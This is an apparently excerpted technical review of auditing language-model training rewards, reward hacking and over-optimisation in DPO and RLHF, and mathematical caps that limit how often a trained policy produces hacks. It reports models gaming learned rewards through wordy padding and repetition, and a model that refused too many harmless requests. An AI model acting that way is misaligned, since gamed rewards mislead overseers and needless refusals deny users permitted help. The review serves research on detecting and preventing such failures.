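A scorer trained on this task learns the log density ratio. If response i came from the trained model, the probability of drawing this set of responses is π(y_i|x) times the baseline probabilities of all the others, which equals the density ratio of response i times the baseline probabilities of all K + 1 responses. The second factor is the same whichever response came from the trained model, so it cancels, as does the partition function. The probability that response i came from the trained model is therefore proportional to its density ratio, and the best possible score is the log of that ratio plus a constant for each prompt.

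In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy's density ratios are 0.43, 1.17 and 3.18. Suppose K is 4 and the set contains two copies of A, two of B and one of C. The chance that C came from the trained model is 50%, compared with 18% for each B and 7% for each A. If training had changed nothing, each response would have a 20% chance.

When K is 1, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the trained model's response as the winner. But the label records only which model wrote each response, and no person has judged them.

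Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B models that they had trained with PPO on five known reward models. With K at 4 and 50,000 sets of responses, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the abstract quotes only the 0.89. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84–88% of the time. Using only 5,000 sets lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79, while using 100,000 did not improve it. Part of the remaining gap between the recovered and true rewards may come from the PPO training, because the scorer can recover only the change that training made.

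They also trained a new policy from the same baseline on the recovered reward. In a comparison of several methods, this policy achieved 94% of the original gain in true reward. GPT-4 preferred its outputs to those of the original trained model 48% of the time, compared with 18% for the baseline. Its KL divergence from the original trained model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the baseline, so about half of the difference remained. DPO came closer, with a divergence of 0.018, when the researchers used the trained model's responses as preferred and the baseline's as rejected. Copying the model's behaviour therefore does not require a separate scorer, but a separate scorer has the advantage that researchers can examine its components.

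### Finding the features behind a hack

Like an explicit reward model, the scorer ends in a linear head. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Because the head is linear, the original score is approximately a constant plus the sum of each feature's activation times a fixed weight.

The researchers then collect examples of a known hack and compute each feature's average contribution to their scores. They subtract the feature's average contribution on ordinary responses and divide by the standard deviation of its contribution on those responses. They flag the feature if the result is above 2 and the feature raises the scores of the hacked examples. Suppose a feature for padded lists adds 0.2 on average to the scores of ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds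 1.1 on average to the scores of hacked ones. Its result is (1.1 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 3, so they flag it. A feature for relevant content that adds an average of 1.5 to both gets 0, even though it contributes more to the score.

For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, this procedure flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the text that activated each one, and the descriptions fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the 19 flagged features covered refusal phrases, hedging and mentions of safety.

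The total contribution of the flagged features can also be used to detect hacks. Beigi and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Its AUROC was 0.86–0.91 on three kinds of hack, compared with 0.68–0.72 for the original reward model's score and 0.58–0.79 for simple rules such as response length.

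Training against the flagged features reduced the hacking. In a setting with a known true reward, the gap between the reward PPO had optimised and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best of five existing remedies. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Beigi and colleagues report that the models' general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original.

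The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each hack, so an auditor must already know what kind of hack to look for. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that avoids this requirement. Obj-Disco prompts a language model to describe in plain words how responses change over successive stages of training. It keeps the description that best explains the part of the reward still unexplained, then repeats. The resulting lists of descriptions captured over 90% of the behaviour of several open-source reward models. In a safety test, they showed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. However, Obj-Disco needs the reward scores and saved copies of the model from throughout training, which outside auditors rarely have.

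### Three audits of toxicity training

Overlapping teams at Imperial College London and elsewhere tested reward recovery in three studies, using models they had trained to write less toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the teams could compare the recovered reward with the true one.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to recover the reward, using Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used max-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the trained model's responses above the baseline's by a clear margin. They kept the language model's hidden representations fixed and trained only a linear layer on top. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

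Both rewards were slightly more accurate than the original classifier, so accuracy on this task does not measure how closely they match the classifier. The method also paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the baseline. Choosing pairs this way requires already suspecting that the training was about toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the rewards they compared had similarly high classification scores, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits a task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developers used.

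Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, report this uncertainty instead of choosing one reward. They start with a broad probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and update it with pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry model. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On the toxicity task, the average reward picked out the trained model's response in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the helpfulness task, both figures were about 73%. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the two models that produce each pair sometimes write similar responses.

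The data were split into five rounds, and the recovered reward was tested after each round by training the baseline on it. With the first round's reward, the trained policy avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, it wrote coherent text and became less toxic by about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. A reward can therefore fit some of a model's behaviour and still fail when a policy optimises it.

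The distribution also helped identify responses for which the recovered reward was unreliable. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords, the variance of the reward distinguished the altered responses from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86–0.88, while a toxicity classifier reached only about 0.55–0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows with distance.

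The distribution can narrow without becoming more accurate. In one comparison, updating in five rounds instead of one made it much narrower, but accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%. If no linear reward can describe the true one, the distribution can narrow around a wrong reward.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures and train a second set of weights to correct them. They tested four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each. When they trained SmolLM2-360M on the rewards recovered this way, about 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

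They also measured STARC, a distance between two rewards that ignores differences in scale and zero point. The results for Pythia-410M with maximum-entropy IRL were:

| Method | F1 score | AUROC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from the reward's own margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

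The last method classified responses best (by F1 and AUROC), but its reward was the furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that it was the closest, which is inconsistent with their own figures. They also prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer rewards that fit, but the true reward may be among those excluded. If the true reward scores two responses almost equally, requiring a large margin between them excludes it.

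### From a recovered reward to what a model wants

Even a perfect record of behaviour does not determine an agent's reward without an assumption about how the agent makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a reward into behaviour the planner. An agent that always picks the action with the highest reward behaves exactly like one that always picks the action with the lowest reward when every reward's sign is reversed. An agent that ignores rewards could also behave the same way. More observations do not help, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward are absurd.

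This problem is less serious for the training reward of a language model than for human preferences. Developers use algorithms that raise a reward, so an auditor has good grounds for rejecting the explanation with the opposite reward. The reward's scale remains unknown, because the trained model and its baseline do not determine β. Knowing the training algorithm supports a conclusion about the reward used in training, but it does not establish how the finished model chooses its words.

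The auditor also tests a recovered reward only on the prompts they sample. Suppose a model behaves differently when a prompt contains a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million. A sample of 50,000 prompts has only about a 5% chance of including that phrase. If it doesn't, a reward that fits every sampled response can still mispredict what the model does when the phrase appears.

Predictions of an agent's behaviour in new situations can fail even when its goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best outcome for patients, which also depends on their blood pressure. Observers and the AI both know how well each treatment works for current patients. The observers want to predict the AI's choice for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.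 Two sets of beliefs the AI might hold about cause and effect fit all the observations, but one favours the first treatment and the other favours the second. Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions under which observers can rule out a choice. These conditions are easier to meet if the new situation was common in the original data.

A reward can accurately summarise a model's behaviour without being represented anywhere in the model. Any two language models define an implicit reward, so finding one is not evidence that the model has a goal. For example, training might strengthen one model's habit of adding caveats to medical answers. Another model might add the same caveats because it has learned to predict which answers will look careful to a judge. If each response has the same probability under both models, their implicit rewards relative to the same baseline are identical.

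*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar point about deception. If a prompt gives a model a deceptive objective, the prompt alone can explain the deception. The paper argues that attributing an objective to the model itself requires causal evidence that the objective organises the model's behaviour. It adds that none of its experiments could show that a deceptive objective had originated in the model.

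*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is harder to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour in language models than in animals. Observers can safely assume that a dog wants food, so they can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model, both goals and beliefs are uncertain. A model that only converses also takes few actions that could contradict what it writes. The paper suggests that software agents may be easier to study because they do more than write text.

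A goal is easier to infer from behaviour when there are only a few possibilities. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gave agents one of four motivations and one of nine belief systems, and had them make thousands of decisions. Classifiers identified the motivation from the decisions with 98–100% accuracy, but the belief systems were harder to tell apart. The researchers had written the short list of motivations themselves, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such list.

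Researchers can also look for a reward inside the model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe, a small network that reads a model's activations, to predict whether a response will earn a reward, and identifies a small set of "value neurons" whose activations carry this information. However, a model's activations could indicate that an answer is likely to be correct without this information affecting which words the model chooses. One way to test whether it does is to change the activity of these neurons and see whether the model's choices change as the reward predicts.

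## What is reward hacking when there is no separate reward model?

In RLHF, a policy can hack its reward by finding responses that a separate reward model overrates. DPO has no separate model to exploit, and its policy generates no responses during training. It still optimises how well the implicit reward predicts the recorded choices. Reward hacking in DPO means that this prediction keeps improving while the policy's responses get worse.

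The implicit reward also rises on the policy's own responses, where it averages β KL(π ‖ π_ref). This average increases as the policy moves further from the reference, whether or not people like the responses. Plotting true quality against KL divergence therefore shows whether responses still improve as the implicit reward rises.

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, guessed in an early online discussion of DPO that reward hacking had "shifted from an explicit to implicit problem rather than being eliminated". He suggested studying this the way others had studied over-optimisation of explicit reward models.

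### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and SLiC, each with seven values of β. IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between two responses, while SLiC stops pushing them apart once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

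With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only 25% of the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. This decline happened during the first pass over the data, so repeated passes cannot explain it. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

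The curves fit a formula from the earlier research on explicit reward models:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

R is quality, and a and b are fitted constants. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is gone by 55. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality more strongly than they support this formula.

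Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which policies would write better summaries. A length penalty changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not its only cause.

A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but later experiments found the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so they knew the true reward. With β at 0.01, their DPO-trained Llama-3.2-3B peaked after training on 30–40% of the data. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7 and 35 billion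 parameters and found that models with very large margins could have lower win rates.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation is intrinsic to preference-based training and not specific to RLHF. The experiments show that removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation, but the largest IPO model mostly avoided it, so they don't show that it is inevitable.

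### Margins without a limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified one cause in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and nine prefer A. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. The policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 9 when β is 1 but by only 1.25 when β is 10, so the larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

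If A wins all ten comparisons, the loss has no minimum, just as with pairs that have only one label. It keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.105 at a margin of 2.2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so training pushes the probability of B toward zero, whatever the value of β.

Unanimous results are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all choose A 51% of the time, and ten will do so 11% of the time.

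β still affects how far a training run gets. Raising the margin by one point requires the difference between the two log density ratios to grow by 1/β, so a small β means more movement for the same margin. This fits the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, in which the final KL divergence clearly depended on β.

An explicit reward model has the same flaw in principle, but in practice regularisation keeps its scores finite, and RLHF's KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy makes them equally likely, and the reward model scores A five points higher. The optimal policy then produces B 0.7% of the time when β is 1 and 27% of the time when β is 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model whose scores can be kept finite.

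IPO and SLiC have finite margin targets and still over-optimised, so unlimited margins cannot be the whole explanation. A policy can also keep the margin between two responses fixed while moving probability to a third response that nobody compared.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why DPO's loss does little to prevent this. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately a constant, plus a term that falls as the margin grows, plus a penalty on the squared margin. If the compared responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared penalty would match that of a KL penalty. But the responses in a fixed dataset come from the reference policy or another model, so the gradients match only while the policy stays near the reference. Further away, the squared penalty can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise the probability of responses outside the data.

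### Where the probability goes

When DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, some other responses must gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that training on a single prompt with one-word answers is enough to cause this. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability moved to harmless variants such as "yes".

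A token's logit is the inner product of its row of weights in the final layer with the hidden representation. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction can remove most of what they share. In this made-up example, the rows have two numbers and only the hidden representation changes:

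| Answer | Row of weights | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (2, −1) | −3 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 10% | 46% |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, 1), which points towards "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2β, so the DPO loss falls even though the model has become much more likely to give the opposite answer.

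The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than harmful answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though no label had ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden representations, training raised the refusal rates instead.

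Probability can also move to the output that is already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The probabilities become 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains 10 points, mostly from the second and third tokens, because the rejected token had only 1% to begin with.

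In DPO, the push towards the preferred response cancels this effect where both responses share the preceding text. After they diverge, that push no longer offsets the downward push on the rejected response's tokens. Ren and Sutherland found that preferred responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely during DPO. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. This can make a model repeat stock phrases.

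They then tried to remedy this by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which seems counterintuitive. This made those responses more likely, which weakened the squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat the one trained without this change in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The improvement suggests that squeezing had reduced quality.

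A model can improve even as the preferred responses become less likely. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as this happened and declined only later. Shi and colleagues found that a slightly lower probability for the preferred responses went with more varied outputs and better results on new prompts. They propose tracking how evenly the model spreads probability over its ten most likely tokens. If this evenness starts to fall while the preferred responses are becoming less likely, the model may be concentrating probability on other tokens.

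### Hacking close to the reference

Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that limiting the policy's drift by keeping the KL divergence small does not always prevent reward hacking. They describe two types, both caused by responses that appear so rarely in the comparisons that chance determines how good they look.

In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good. Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of comparisons between good answers and one comparison that includes a bad answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is one point lower than the other's wins 27% of the time. If the bad answer wins, it has won every comparison it appears in, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

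In Type II reward hacking, a good response looks bad. The reference policy may already favour an excellent answer that appears only once in the data and happens to lose its comparison. Training then makes the policy worse. This can easily happen when developers use comparisons of other models' responses, because the answers their own model favours may be rare in the data.

Rashidinejad and Tian constructed examples of both types with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. They restricted the policy's logits to the range from 0 to 1, so it could make no response more than 2.7 times as likely as another. In the Type I example, the data covered the best response well, but DPO and IPO still had at least a 9.9% chance of ending more than 0.15 below the best available policy's average reward. In the Type II example, training started from the best available policy, and the chance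 of ending more than 0.1 below its average reward was again at least 9.9%. χPO, which penalizes large density ratios more strongly, failed in both examples for the smaller values of β that they analysed.

Under this restriction, a policy that starts with three equally likely responses cannot exceed a KL divergence of about 0.12. It can still lose reward, because the divergence measures how much probability has moved, not whether better responses have become more likely.

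These results show that such failures can occur, but not how often they do in real language models. They don't contradict the guarantee that Huang and colleagues proved for χPO, because that guarantee assumes the compared responses come from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian designed a method to counter both types of failure, and it scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. That gain doesn't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from either type. The drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed fits neither type, since it did not depend on luck making a bad response win a comparison or a good one lose.

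## What would a bound on the implicit reward guarantee?

If a policy's implicit reward never exceeds B, then the density ratio between the policy and the reference policy never exceeds e^(B/β). Behaviour that is rare under the reference policy therefore stays fairly rare after training, even if the reward used in training is badly wrong. The guarantee is stronger when B/β is smaller and when bad behaviour is rarer under the reference policy.

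### From a reward bound to a harm bound

Let h(y) be the harm that response y does, measured by any number that is zero or more. A policy's average harm is the sum of π(y|x) h(y) over all responses. Under the bound, each π(y|x) is at most e^(B/β) π_ref(y|x), so

E_π[ h(y) ] ≤ e^(B/β) · E_ref[ h(y) ],

where E_π averages over the policy's responses and E_ref over the reference's. Nobody has to detect the harm, or even know what it is, for the inequality to hold. If h is 1 for reward hacks and 0 for everything else, the two averages are probabilities. With B/β at 2, a hack that the reference produces once in 10,000 responses can appear at most 7.4 times in 10,000.

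No weaker condition gives such a general guarantee, because if the policy made even one response more than e^(B/β) times as likely, the inequality would fail for a harm that came only from that response.

The same bound appears in work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the first model as under the safe one, the first model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce something substantially similar to the work. The safe model is very unlikely to produce a long passage of the work by accident, so the first model's probability of doing so can be tiny even when 2^k is large.

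### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Two ways of choosing responses have a built-in cap on the implicit reward. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the first, the quantilizer. It ranks the reference's responses by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so the implicit reward is at most β log(1/q). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as relying on the reference, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

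In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 never gives A and doubles the probabilities of B and C to 0.8 and 0.2. Quantilizers get the highest average reward possible under their cap because they raise probabilities to the cap, starting with the best response, until no probability is left to assign. RLHF's optimum made C 3.18 times as likely as under the reference and had an average reward of 1.10. A quantilizer with the same cap reaches 1.32.

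Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for a designer whose written reward leaves something out. If the missing part is never positive and averages −k over the reference's responses, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of those responses has a true performance of at least its average written reward minus k/q. Suppose k is 0.01 and the average written reward is 3 for the top 10% of responses and 3.5 for the top 1%. The guaranteed performance is then 2.9 for the top 10% but only 2.5 for the top 1%, so choosing more selectively weakens the guarantee here.

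Carey also shows that this guarantee fails if the missing part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% might choose only the harmful ones. The harm bound still holds if we count harms separately from benefits. The reference's average harm is 10, so the quantilizer's is at most 100 times that, or 1,000.

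The second method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. The density ratio is therefore at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two responses have the same reward:

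π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When n = 4, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.06, 0.59 and 0.34, so C is about 3.4 times as likely as before.

Both methods use only the order of the rewards. If a hack would already rank first with a reward of 3, neither method produces it more often when a faulty reward model scores it at 1,000. In RLHF, the same error can greatly increase the hack's probability.

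### Rewards with a limited range

The implicit reward is also capped at RLHF's optimum if the explicit reward model's scores have a limited range. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. At the exact optimum, the implicit rewards differ from one another by the same amounts as the explicit ones, so by at most R. The implicit rewards can't all be positive, because a policy cannot make every response more likely than the reference policy does. At least one is therefore 0 or below, so none can exceed R.

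Huang and colleagues derive a much lower cap on the density ratio, z, for χPO, their alternative to DPO. For χPO's ideal policy, β(z + log z) differs between responses by at most R. Some response has a z of 1 or less, so z + log z is at most 1 for that response and at most 1 + R/β for any other. Therefore, z can't exceed 1 + R/β for any response.

Suppose that R is 1 and the reference produces a certain hack once in a million responses. The two caps limit its probability as follows:

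| β | Cap for RLHF's optimum | Hack at most | Cap for χPO's optimum | Hack at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 11 | 11 in a million |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^43 | no useful limit | 101 | 101 in a million |

RLHF's optimal policy can come very close to its cap. If the reward model scores the hack 1 and everything else 0, the optimal policy produces the hack about 2.2% of the time when β is 0.1 and almost always when β is 0.01. Once β falls below about 0.07, the guarantee no longer limits how often the policy can produce this hack. Huang and colleagues describe 0.05 as a standard choice for DPO, and at that value the cap is about 485 million.

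The same β is a stronger penalty in χPO than in RLHF, so the lower caps also limit how much probability good responses can gain. Both caps assume that training reaches the exact optimum for a reward with a known range, but DPO's loss does not set that range.

### Limits on an average

A cap on the implicit reward applies to each response separately, so it is a pointwise limit. A KL penalty limits the average log density ratio, which can be small even if a few responses have enormous ratios. The chi-squared divergence is also an average, but it uses the ratio itself:

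χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1.

(Huang and colleagues define it as half this amount.) Suppose a policy makes the one-in-a-million hack more common and scales down all other responses equally:

| New probability of the hack | Its log density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

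Raising the hack's probability to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). A developer who monitored only the KL divergence would probably not notice the change. A limit of 1 on the KL divergence lets the hack's probability rise to about 9.5%, while a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence keeps it to about 0.1%.

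A bound on KL divergence, which is an average, can allow very different probabilities of the hack. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 100, this bound is about 3.6, and best-of-n sampling produces the hack at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 could produce it 31% of the time.

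Vyas and colleagues show that a KL limit gives a bound like the pointwise one, with δ added to the probability of harm, if the log density ratio is also close to its average for all but a fraction δ of the policy's responses. In the example, the ratio is far above average exactly when the policy hacks. If the policy hacks in 1% of its responses, δ is at least 1%, so the bound cannot rule the hack out.

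### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can even gain arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily small. They treat the explicit reward as the true utility of a response plus an error. Their result applies when the rewards of the reference's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

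Suppose the chance that a reference response has a reward above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The reference's average reward is then 2. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t gains about 20 in average reward, whether t is a thousand or a million:

| t | Reference's chance of exceeding t | Policy's chance | Density ratio above t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.08 |
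| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.00015 |

If errors cause the extreme rewards and true utility is light-tailed, true utility ends up no higher than the reference's, because nearly all responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A pointwise cap prevents this. With a cap of 100, the average reward in this example could not exceed 200, and reaching rewards above a million would soon violate the cap.

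The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which might still allow true utility to improve. They also proved that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit.

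They concede that real errors are probably not independent of utility. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is exact except on responses of middling utility, where its errors are large but light-tailed. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from these middling responses, so true utility stops improving as selection for high reward becomes stricter.

They examined two open reward models to see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, for a gain in average reward of about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part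 of the possible texts, so it could have missed more extreme scores.

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping scores to bound them can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developers clip large profits and losses, the agent's reward no longer reflects how large they are.

### A guarantee about the true reward

The harm bound limits losses but doesn't show whether the policy has improved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the gain in true reward. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation of r with the true reward among the reference's responses, where r is above zero. They measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward among the reference's responses. For a single response to a prompt, their theorem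 becomes

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ) ].

The proof splits the proxy into a part that is linear in the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most this standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

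If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the policy may have become worse. For the policy that hacks 1% of the time, the divergence is about 100 and the subtracted term is 6. The average proxy reward would then have to rise by more than six standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

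Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as ending with less true reward than the reference, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. Under this definition, developers can rule out hacking whenever the bound is zero or higher. To do so, they must estimate r, which requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference's responses. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy will bring the bound above zero. It also requires finite standard deviations, which the heavy-tailed example lacks.

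For an agent that acts over many steps, the theorem compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the policies' choices in a given situation is not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in a simulation of diabetes treatment that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

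### Where the cap has to hold

Developers can easily check the implicit reward on their training pairs, but the harm bound requires a cap on every response. In the earlier example where labelers compared only A and B, one policy with the right margin gave C a probability of 90%. With β at 1, its implicit rewards for A and B were −2.8 and −1.8, below any positive cap, while C's was 2.2. Huang and colleagues clip the margins in χPO's loss, which covers only the pairs in the dataset, but their proof separately assumes a limit for every response. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling avoid this difficulty because they select only from responses the reference policy generates.

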